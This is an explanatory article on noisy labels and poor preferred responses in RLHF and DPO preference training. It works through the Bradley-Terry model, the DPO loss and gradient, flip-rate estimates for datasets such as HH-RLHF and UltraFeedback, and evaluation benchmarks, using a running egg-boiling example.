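# Noisy Labels and Low-Quality Preferred Responses in Preference Training of Language Models

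## What is a preference pair, and how can its preferred response be bad?

Preference training is the stage of building a chat model in which developers tune it on comparisons between responses. Each comparison is stored as a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better. The response marked as better is the preferred response (many papers write "chosen"), the other is the rejected response, and the mark is the label. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the usual reason for using comparisons is that it is much easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

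A preference pair can be flawed in more than one way. The label may mark the worse response as preferred, or it may contradict other labels. The label may also be correct but the preferred response poor, because the other response is even worse. Either way, a bad response enters training as the better one, but the causes and remedies differ.

### One prompt through RLHF

A pretrained language model has only learned to continue text, so given the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk?", it may well continue with more questions about eggs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer instead. Someone supplies a good response, such as "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water", and training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in that response, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. After many thousands of examples, the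 model answers questions and becomes the starting model for preference training.

In the standard recipe, the starting model writes two responses to a prompt and a human labeller picks one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this recipe before proposing an alternative. If the model writes "Six minutes, then cold water" and "Fifteen minutes", and the labeller picks the first, that becomes the preferred response. In many public datasets, other models write the responses and a strong model judges them. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of this kind, pairs the top-rated response to a prompt with a randomly drawn lower-rated one. The preferred response in such a dataset may be far better or far worse than anything the model being trained would write.

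Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, and a label gives only an order. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

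The sign ≻ means "wins against", the upright bar means "given", and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives the higher-scored response 73%, and a lead of three gives it 95%. Even judges who follow the model perfectly will therefore pick the lower-scored response 27% of the time when the gap is one point, so we should expect some wrong labels. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so it gives the same probability for a pair scored 9 and 8 as for a pair scored 2 and 1.

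Developers then train a reward model to estimate the hidden scores. It is usually a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimises the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

which is small when the preferred response scores well above its rival and large when the order is reversed.

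Now the language model writes fresh responses to the egg prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards the high scorers. This whole sequence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The quantity it maximises is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The average is over prompts and the responses that the model in training writes. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows large when the trained model often produces text that the starting model would rarely produce. The number β sets the strength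 of the penalty for this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The responses in the dataset shaped the reward model, but the language model now learns from responses it generates itself, so it never has to copy the ones in the dataset.

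### The same pair in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective with no separate reward model and no fresh responses. Its derivation starts from a known result: the best possible solution to the objective above, π*, is the starting model reweighted by reward,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. Computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward:

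r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference of their scores. The awkward term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the model in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss, again averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

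The first logarithm is the change in the preferred response's log-probability since the start of training, and the second is the same change for the rejected response. The implicit margin is the whole expression inside σ, which is β times the difference between these two changes. With a larger β, a smaller shift in the probabilities produces the same margin, so β again keeps the model near its starting point.

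Before the first training step, the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. Let β be 0.1, and suppose training raises the log-probability of "Six minutes, then cold water" by 4 and lowers that of "Fifteen minutes" by 6. The margin is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred text up and that of the rejected text down, most strongly when the model has the pair in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would also be 0.31 if the log-probability of the good answer had fallen by 2 and that of the bad one by 12.

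DPO uses the preference data much more directly than RLHF does. It trains the model to assign a higher probability to the preferred response itself, regardless of who wrote it or how good it is.

### Four defects that are easy to confuse

The egg prompt is enough to show all four. The responses below are invented.

| Defect | Preferred response | Rejected response | What relabelling does |
|---|---|---|---|
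| Wrong label | "Fifteen minutes." | "Six minutes, then cold water." | Swaps the two and mends the pair |
| Near-tie forced into a choice | "Six minutes, then cold water." | "Boil it for six minutes and cool it in cold water." | Tosses the coin again |
| Inconsistent labels | One judge: "Six minutes." Another judge: "Six minutes for a large egg from the fridge, a little less for a small one. Cool it at once or the yolk will set." | The other response, in each case | Settles the matter by majority and hides the split |
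| Poor preferred response | "A few minutes, it depends." | "Fifteen minutes." | Nothing, since the label is already right |

The simplest case is a wrong label, also called a flipped label, where the worse response in the pair is marked as preferred. The share of pairs with flipped labels is the flip rate, written ε. Estimates of the flip rate in real datasets depend on whose judgement counts as the truth.

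When two responses are almost equally good, neither choice is clearly wrong. Lambert shows two ChatGPT responses he was asked to compare that had almost the same content. Some interfaces let the labeller declare a tie, while others force a choice, for example with an eight-point scale that has no midpoint. Developers then commonly reduce the rating to a binary choice before training, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one get the same label. The standard DPO loss gives them equal weight.

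Careful people can give inconsistent labels. When comparing answers to a cooking question, one person may prefer a number and another an explanation, and neither is mistaken. One person's judgments may also drift over a long labelling session. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score and doesn't represent who judged it, so these disagreements can only appear as randomness. Lambert considers it still an open question whether to treat them as noise or as information about different users.

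In the last row of the table, the label is correct but neither response is good. Competent cooks would agree that "A few minutes, it depends" is better than "Fifteen minutes", which gives a hard yolk. Calling this label noise leads to the wrong repair, because checking the labels can't add a good response to the pair. If a weak model writes both responses to each of ten thousand prompts, and the judges who compare them never err or disagree, the flip rate is zero. Every preferred response may still be worse than what the model about to be trained on the pairs would have written.

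*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes the quality of the response texts from the accuracy of the labels. It attributes uneven quality to differences in writers' skill and to the practice of mixing human responses with machine-written ones to save money. It also proposes a workable test in which the model in training answers the same prompt and a reward model scores both that answer and the preferred response. If the model's own answer scores higher, the pair is removed. The test is only as good as the reward model, but it shows that whether a preferred response is poor depends on the model being trained. "A few minutes, it depends" would be an improvement for a model that had been answering "Fifteen minutes", but it is worse than what the starting model in this example can already write, "Six minutes, then cold water".

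A pair with poor text can still be useful. As Lambert points out, the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative shown. Even if every response to a prompt is wrong, a model can still learn from the comparison if the label is good. It learns from the quality gap, meaning how much better the preferred response is than the rejected one. This gap can vary independently of the responses' absolute quality, and a Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap, as with the 2-and-1 pair from earlier.

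### How to tell whether a model has got worse

The main concern is a decline in conversational ability, which is how well a model follows instructions and answers open-ended prompts. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so conversational ability can only be measured indirectly.

The simplest measure is the win rate against the starting model. Both models answer the same prompts, and a human or a strong language model picks the better response to each. A result of 50% means no net change, and a result clearly below 50% means that preference training made the model worse, at least on those prompts and by that judge's taste. The judge's taste is the measure's weak point. Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 tend to prefer longer responses and responses like their own. Preference training tends to make responses longer, so a rising win rate may partly reflect the added length.

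AlpacaEval 2 compares the tested model with a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, instead of the starting model. For each of 805 instructions, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. To detect a loss relative to the starting model, one has to test the starting model too and compare the two scores. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length badly distorted scores in the original version. GPT-4 Turbo's score against itself, 50% by construction, fell to 22.9% when the prompt told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible.

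Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with one term for the model, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero then estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. With this correction, the same experiment gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the correction doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled score of a single Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters varied between 23% and 29%, depending only on the length its instructions called for. A gap of a few points between two models that differ in verbosity may therefore partly reflect length.

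*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which scores responses with short programs instead of a judge. Its 541 prompts use 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. A strict score takes the response as it stands. A loose score also accepts a response that passes once the program has removed formatting marks or an opening line like "Sure, here it is". This scoring is objective, but it covers only a narrow range of instructions. IFEval leaves out requests such as a funny tone, because there is no exact test for whether a response satisfies them. It also doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a model told to answer the egg question in under ten words without commas would pass with "Boil it for fifteen minutes."

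Datasets can rank differently on IFEval than on judged quality. In the SFT experiments of *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on a better subset raised scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full data still gave the highest IFEval score. Anyone reporting that some data "hurt the model" should therefore name the measure used.

Knowledge tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, measure little of a model's conversational ability, but they are useful here for detecting a wider loss of ability. Lambert describes their scores as hard to change after pretraining, so that a drop of 10 to 20 points usually means something in the training run is broken. A steady MMLU score does not rule out other problems, because a model can keep its facts and still become vague or long-winded.

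All of these scores also vary from run to run. Lambert reports average standard deviations of 1.24 points for a recent version of AlpacaEval, 0.88 for IFEval and 0.22 for MMLU, based on three runs each of 14 reasoning models. A two-point drop between a single pair of runs could therefore be chance on AlpacaEval, but it is well outside the noise on MMLU.

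## How many preference pairs are wrong, inconsistent or poor?

Estimates of the flip rate in real preference data range from about 1% to 48%, with many between 20% and 40%. They vary partly because datasets differ and partly because nobody has true labels to check against. Researchers instead compare each label with one from an expert, another crowd worker, a language model or a statistical filter, and count the disagreements. Figures for poor preferred responses are much scarcer, because checking labels doesn't show whether the preferred response is good.

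### Estimates by source of label

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected rates of noisy preferences from earlier work, which ranged from 20% to 40%. They call a preference noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice.

| Source of the label | Data | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
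| Crowd workers | MT-Bench (chat questions) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| AI judges | TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 22% |
| AI judges | HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | about 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21.3–27% |
| Reward models | SHP (answers on Reddit) | 26.3% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers researched on the web) | 34.8% |
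| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 35.5–36.8% |

For AI judges and reward models, the "ground truth" is in practice a human label, so the noise rate is the share of human choices that the model does not match. If a labeller preferred the fifteen-minute egg and a reward model scores the six-minute answer higher, the pair counts as the reward model's error. These rows therefore mix the models' errors with the labellers'. On MT-Bench, the only dataset here with both human and AI labels, the AI judges' range of noise rates is slightly lower than the crowd workers'.

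HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used preference datasets, shows how such labels come about. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowd workers chat with Anthropic's models and choose between two responses at every turn. They picked workers for the quality of their writing, without testing their choices, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. They discarded every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, which should have removed many near-ties. Even so, when the researchers judged about 320 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with broken web links.

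### From disagreement to a flip rate

Agreement of 63% would mean a flip rate of 37% only if the researchers were never wrong. Suppose instead that every pair has one right answer and that two judges each miss it with probability ε, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

With 63% agreement, this gives an ε of about 25%. The estimate from the same 320 pairs is therefore 25% or 37%, depending on how much error one assumes in the researchers' own labels.

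Later studies have measured agreement on other pairs. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new annotators of items from HH-RLHF matched the original label 59% of the time. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports that two annotators of the same pair agreed 72.1% of the time. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how to test automatic judges of AI agents, three people judged 150 pairs. They were unanimous on 51% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed 68% of the time on average. The table applies the formula to all four results and gives the published chance-corrected scores (Krippendorff's α or Fleiss' κ), on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

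| Study | Agreement | Chance-corrected | ε, if each pair has one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | 59% with the original label | 0.25 among the new annotators | 29% |
| Bai and colleagues | 63% | – | 25% |
| *PADMÉ* | 68% | 0.35 | 20% |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | 72% | 0.42 | 17% |

Ties account for a good part of the disagreement. Five annotators judged 120 pairs for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) and could declare a tie. Their overall agreement was moderate (α = 0.47), but in 63% of their disagreements, one annotator chose a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed well (average κ = 0.68). If the interface had forced a choice, annotators would have labeled many of those ties at random, and a later audit would have counted about half of those labels as wrong.

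Using several annotators per item makes labels more reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the reliability score was 0.57 for one annotator's grade and 0.80 for a panel's average grade, although the two figures come from different statistics. HH-RLHF had only one annotator per item, so no vote could correct an individual's mistake.

### Estimates from a statistical filter

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab to estimate noise without a second judge. This open-source tool flags an item when a classifier trained on the dataset confidently contradicts the item's label. It flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP, but only 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 3.58% of HelpSteer and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Human error can't explain the contrast, because HelpSteer, like HH-RLHF and SHP, was labelled by people.

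The format of the data is a likelier explanation. Pan and colleagues model each response by itself. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF suit this approach because they include a separate rating for each response, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons. The 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are about twice the dataset's 161,000 training pairs, which suggests that each response became a separate sample, labelled good if it was preferred and bad if it was rejected. Such a label can look wrong even when the comparison is right. "A few minutes, it depends" would count as good because it beat "Fifteen minutes", but a classifier trained on many better answers could reasonably flag it as mislabelled.

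If that is what happened, 38.97% includes poor preferred responses and good rejected ones as well as wrong labels, so it isn't a flip rate. The SHP figure is close to what a classifier would produce if it could hardly tell the two classes apart. A reward model that compares the two responses disagrees with SHP's labels only 26.3% of the time, according to the rates Gao and colleagues collected.

The low figures may be unreliable too, because a filter of this kind finds only labels that differ from those of similar examples. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, the classifier learns the mistake and doesn't flag it.

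### What the audit of HH-RLHF removed

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, audited HH-RLHF by asking GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better, regardless of the original label. Their cleaned version is called CHH-RLHF. From a training set of 76,256 pairs they removed 3,604, or 4.7%:

- 2,368 vague pairs, on which GPT-4 split two to two
- 634 toxic pairs, in which the preferred response was itself harmful or abusive
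- 548 repetitive pairs, in which the two responses were identical
- 54 empty pairs, in which one response was blank

In a mild example of a toxic pair, the preferred response told the user, "I think you need to get a new mom." Toxic pairs were rare in the training set but made up 903 of the 2,307 pairs in the harmlessness test set. Crowd workers on the harmlessness task were trying to provoke the model and continued each conversation from the more harmful response, so in later turns they often had no acceptable response to choose.

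For a much larger group of 20,938 pairs, 27% of the training set, GPT-4 preferred the response marked as rejected at least three times out of four. Liu and colleagues call these pairs "opposite" and kept them because GPT-4's verdict was consistent. If GPT-4 is right about all of them, the original flip rate is at least 27%, close to the 28–30% that Gao and colleagues list for AI judges on the same data. But consistency doesn't show that GPT-4 is right, because its four answers share whatever bias it has.

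Among the test pairs that Liu and colleagues kept, GPT-4 reversed 24% of the helpfulness labels from the first round of data collection, in which an early model wrote the responses. It reversed 32% in the next round, where a reward model had first selected the best of several drafts, and 45% in the last, where models already trained with RLHF wrote the responses. The workers probably didn't become that much worse between rounds. Bai and colleagues expected the best responses to become harder to tell apart as quality rose, and a narrower quality gap would bring agreement between any two judges closer to chance. A high rate of disagreement can therefore mean that the responses are good and similar in quality.

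### Wrong labels made by software

UltraFeedback had wrong labels that contradicted the judge's own critiques. The judge, GPT-4, wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score, which developers used to pick the preferred response. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the preferred responses by score and read the ones at the top. Some had the maximum score of 10 but a highly negative critique, which points to a fault in how the scores were processed rather than in GPT-4's judgment.

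Argilla found hundreds of such cases and reported the bug. While working on a fix, the company narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. It then dropped the overall score and rebuilt the pairs by ranking responses on the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The corrected release appears in Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*.

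According to Argilla, the new labels changed the preferred response in about half of the cases. The bug can't account for most of these changes, since it affected only 2,000 examples in a dataset of more than 60,000 pairs. Most must come from the switch between two ways of summarising the same judge's feedback, and neither is obviously the true one. Pan and colleagues' filter, which flagged 6.09% of UltraFeedback, uses a different measure, based on how well each response's rating fits the ratings of similar responses.

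### Whether a true label exists

A flip rate assumes that each pair has a correct label, but the data offer little evidence of which label that is. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the available datasets typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the label. Without knowing who chose the label, or whether that person would choose it again, an auditor can't tell a mistake from a lasting difference in taste.

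In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels don't express a preference. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such "non-attitudes" from preferences that people construct on the spot, faults in the question, and genuine preferences. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, so each can be consistent while judging something different.

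They looked for annotators who contradicted themselves in two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These results concern contested moral judgments, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, as with the egg timings.

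A single label can also conceal a conflict between values. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that the binary version of UltraFeedback reduces four ratings to one label, so when helpfulness and safety favour different responses, the label can match only one of them. A judge with different priorities would choose the other response, and that choice would not be an error.

Shared bias has the opposite effect and makes labels look better than they are. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error. If two judges always pick the longer response, they agree every time, and the formula above gives an error rate of zero. For *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 samples, while AI judges agreed with other AI judges on more than 90%. Agreement alone can't show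 whether the AI judges were more careful or had similar preferences.

### How common are poor preferred responses?

The evidence so far concerns wrong or inconsistent labels, except for the toxic and empty pairs in Liu and colleagues' audit and possibly part of the Cleanlab figure for HH-RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a team at Amazon trained an open chat model, provides evidence on the quality of the preferred responses. The team dropped pairs with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, then scored three public datasets with one reward model.

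| Dataset | Pairs left | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected | Average tokens, preferred | Average tokens, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 | 73 |

The average preferred response in HH-RLHF scored below the average rejected response in either of the other datasets. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these scores, because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero across datasets. HH-RLHF also contains many attempts to provoke the model, and even a sensible refusal may score low.

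The lengths are comparable, and a typical preferred response in HH-RLHF has roughly sixty words, which is plenty to explain how to boil an egg but not much for planning a trip. In the Arena data, the preferred responses are about 70% longer than the rejected ones, either because they contain more information or because voters prefer longer responses.

A fairer test compares answers to the same prompt, and Liu and colleagues ran one for another purpose. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, with PPO, and three postgraduates compared its answers with the preferred responses in the cleaned HH-RLHF test set. When the model was trained with the best of four reward models, its answer was better in 80% of cases, equal in 18% and worse in 2%. With the weakest, it was better in 51% and worse in 25%. The model had already been through preference training, so these figures may overstate how often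 the starting model would have given the better answer. They suggest that most of HH-RLHF's preferred responses, including those whose labels had passed the audit, were worse than what a small model of that generation could write by the end of training.

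## What does a wrong or inconsistent label do during training?

A wrong label makes DPO raise the probability of the worse response and lower that of the better one. This effect is strongest on pairs the model has already learned to order correctly. The harm depends mainly on whether other labels counteract the wrong ones and whether the errors share a pattern.

### The DPO gradient, term by term

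Write m for the implicit margin of a pair. The DPO loss on that pair is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin itself depends on the model's parameters only through the model in training, because the starting model is frozen. So if ∇ stands for the direction in which a change of parameters raises a quantity fastest,

∇m = β [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the loss. Training moves against the gradient, so the step it takes on this pair is proportional to

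β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when the model already orders the two responses as the label does, and close to 1 when it strongly orders them the other way. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the method could make the language model degenerate.

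This expression does not depend on whether the label is right. If someone marks "Fifteen minutes" as better than "Six minutes, then cold water", the two responses trade places, and both the bracket and the margin change sign. The change in the margin alters the weight. From here on, let m be the margin in favour of the truly better response. A right label then has weight σ(−m) and a wrong one σ(m).

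| Margin for the better response | Weight of a right label | Weight of a wrong label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

When the model separates two answers by a margin of m, a wrong label pushes exactly eᵐ times as hard as a right one. Once the margin between the egg answers reaches 2, one wrong label pushes about as hard as seven right ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, consider this a weakness because badly misranked pairs get the most weight, and mislabelled pairs are often among them.

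This imbalance develops during training. At the first step, the margin is zero for every pair, even if the starting model already gives "Six minutes" far more probability than "Fifteen minutes", so a wrong label has the same weight as a right one. A wrong label gains extra weight only after training on right labels, for this pair or similar ones, has built up a margin in the opposite direction.

### When the same comparison recurs

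Suppose many judges label the same egg pair and a share ε of them choose the wrong answer. The average push towards the better response is

(1 − ε) σ(−m) − ε σ(m)

At the start this equals (1 − 2ε)/2, which is positive as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. As the margin grows, the right labels lose weight and the wrong ones gain it. The two sides balance when eᵐ = (1 − ε)/ε, so the margin settles at

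m* = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The balance point m* is 2.20 at a flip rate ε of 0.1, 1.39 at 0.2 and 0.41 at 0.4. If the margin rises above m*, the wrong labels outweigh the right ones and pull it back down, so the heavy weight on contradicted pairs limits the margin here. At the balance point σ(m*) = 1 − ε, so the model's predicted probability that the better response wins equals the fraction of labels that favor it.

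Inconsistent labels have the same effect as wrong ones. If one judge in five sincerely prefers the other egg answer, the margin settles at 1.39, just as it would if one in five had misclicked. That margin accurately summarizes a group whose tastes really differ, though it may suit neither side. It understates how much better the right answer is when the disagreement comes from misclicks.

A reward model trained on the same labels ends up in the same place, because it has the same loss with a score difference where DPO has the implicit margin. Wang and colleagues prove this for both. Their result also covers pairs on which even error-free judges would sometimes pick the lower-scored response. If such judges choose the better response with probability p, the model trained on flipped data learns the probability

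(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p)

With a flip rate of 20%, a true gap of one point shrinks to 0.57 and a gap of three points shrinks to 1.22. The two responses stay in the same order at any flip rate below one half. But large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so the model separates disastrous answers less clearly from merely weaker ones.

In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derived the same balance point and tested it on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained it with DPO at four flip rates and recorded the final gap in log-probability between the two responses. The formula's prediction for that gap is m* divided by β, which was 0.1.

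| Flip rate | Gap by the formula | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 64 |

Flipping even 5% of the labels cuts the gap to about a ninth of its size without flips. The measured gaps follow the predicted order and roughly the predicted proportions, but they are about four times as large as predicted. Xu and colleagues attribute this to interference between pairs that share the same parameters, and they correct for it with one constant fitted to the clean run. The theorem also averages over the noise as if every pair had many independent labels, which is rarely true of real datasets.

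### When each pair has a single label

HH-RLHF, like many preference datasets, has one label per pair. The recorded flip rate for each pair is therefore either 0 or 1, and the formula for m* gives an infinite margin in the label's direction. The weight σ(−m) shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing, and each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

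Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, based an argument about overfitting on this fact. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B. The right margin between their scores is then 1.39. But if the developers ask only one person, that person's choice wins 100% of the time in the data, and one time in five that choice is B. The Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite margin to reproduce a certain win. In the formula for the best possible model, π*, the reward enters as exp(r(x, y)/β), so an infinite margin gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty then no longer keeps the model near its starting point. Asking a few more people helps only partly, since three judges drawn from the same population would still be unanimous about half the time.

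In RLHF, the reward model offers some protection. Its optimal scores on such data would also be infinite, but developers regularise it, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy during reinforcement learning. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental safeguard. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose another loss, IPO, that gives the margin a finite target.

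The experiments by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues involve no language model. In one, the whole dataset consists of three possible responses and one comparison for each pair. DPO moved all the probability to the response that won both its comparisons, at every penalty strength they tried, and the result was nearly identical across ten random seeds. The effect should be weaker in a language model, because the model can't adjust each response's probability separately and developers stop training long before the margins approach their limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy.

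The margin also grows in language models. In a clean run by Xu and colleagues, the gap in log-probability reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, and on six further models it ended between 204 and 629. It is less clear whether this growth does any damage. Xu and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.13) between margin and accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, and they warn against predicting the quality of a model's answers from its margins. A larger margin also doesn't mean that the preferred response has become more likely, because the probabilities of both responses can fall.

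A wrong label on a pair seen once does its full damage only if the model memorises it, which means fitting the pair against the pattern in the rest of the data. *ChronoSelect* (2025) reports that early work showed neural networks can memorise a dataset whose labels are completely random, and that later work showed they tend to learn simple, general patterns first.

In two experiments, models learned the correct pattern first and memorised the wrong labels later. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on additions, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answers to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although the training data had never shown those answers. Later they memorised almost all the wrong answers, but still added correctly on new sums. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical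 Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained small networks with 20% wrong labels. After five passes through the data, the networks still predicted the correct label for 96% of the mislabelled examples. Memorisation began after about ten passes, and by 200 the networks had memorised 96–98% of the wrong labels. Here memorisation reduced accuracy on new examples, which peaked before memorisation began and then declined.

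Networks do not always fit clean labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes arithmetic tasks on which networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the clean ones at the very start of training, when every training step used the whole dataset. The paper's explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger signal per example. DPO can likewise give a wrongly labeled pair more weight once margins have formed.

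All three experiments used ordinary labels rather than preference pairs, and the harmful memorisation took many passes. Preference training is usually much shorter, often one to three passes, so it probably stays mostly in the phase where the shared pattern dominates. Extra passes over noisy pairs are a risk.

### Why random errors cancel and shared ones don't

Preference training works even when most pairs have only one label and some of those labels are wrong, because all the pairs update the same parameters. The egg pair with the wrong label is one of thousands in which a judge compared an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, about pasta, tyre pressure or train fares. Each pair pushes the model towards accuracy or away from it. These pushes add up, so the correct labels outweigh a few isolated errors.

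How many pairs this takes follows from a short calculation. Count a right label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The average over N labels is then about 1 − 2ε, give or take a chance fluctuation of at most about 1/√N. Errors shrink the signal and more data shrink the fluctuation, so to keep the ratio between them constant, N has to grow in proportion to

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

By this rule, a flip rate of 10% requires 1.6 times as many pairs as clean data, 20% requires 2.8 times, and 40% requires 25 times. At 50%, no number of pairs is enough because the labels carry no information.

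Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that the same factor governs DPO and several related losses after a limited number of training steps. Their proof assumes random flips and data that form two clusters in the model's internal representation, one for each answer that the labels can favour. When the clusters are tight and far apart, the model misorders almost no new pairs until the flip rate nears one half. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach a matching result for a corrected version of the DPO loss. Their bound on the error grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) and falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so the number of pairs needed for a given error bound again grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

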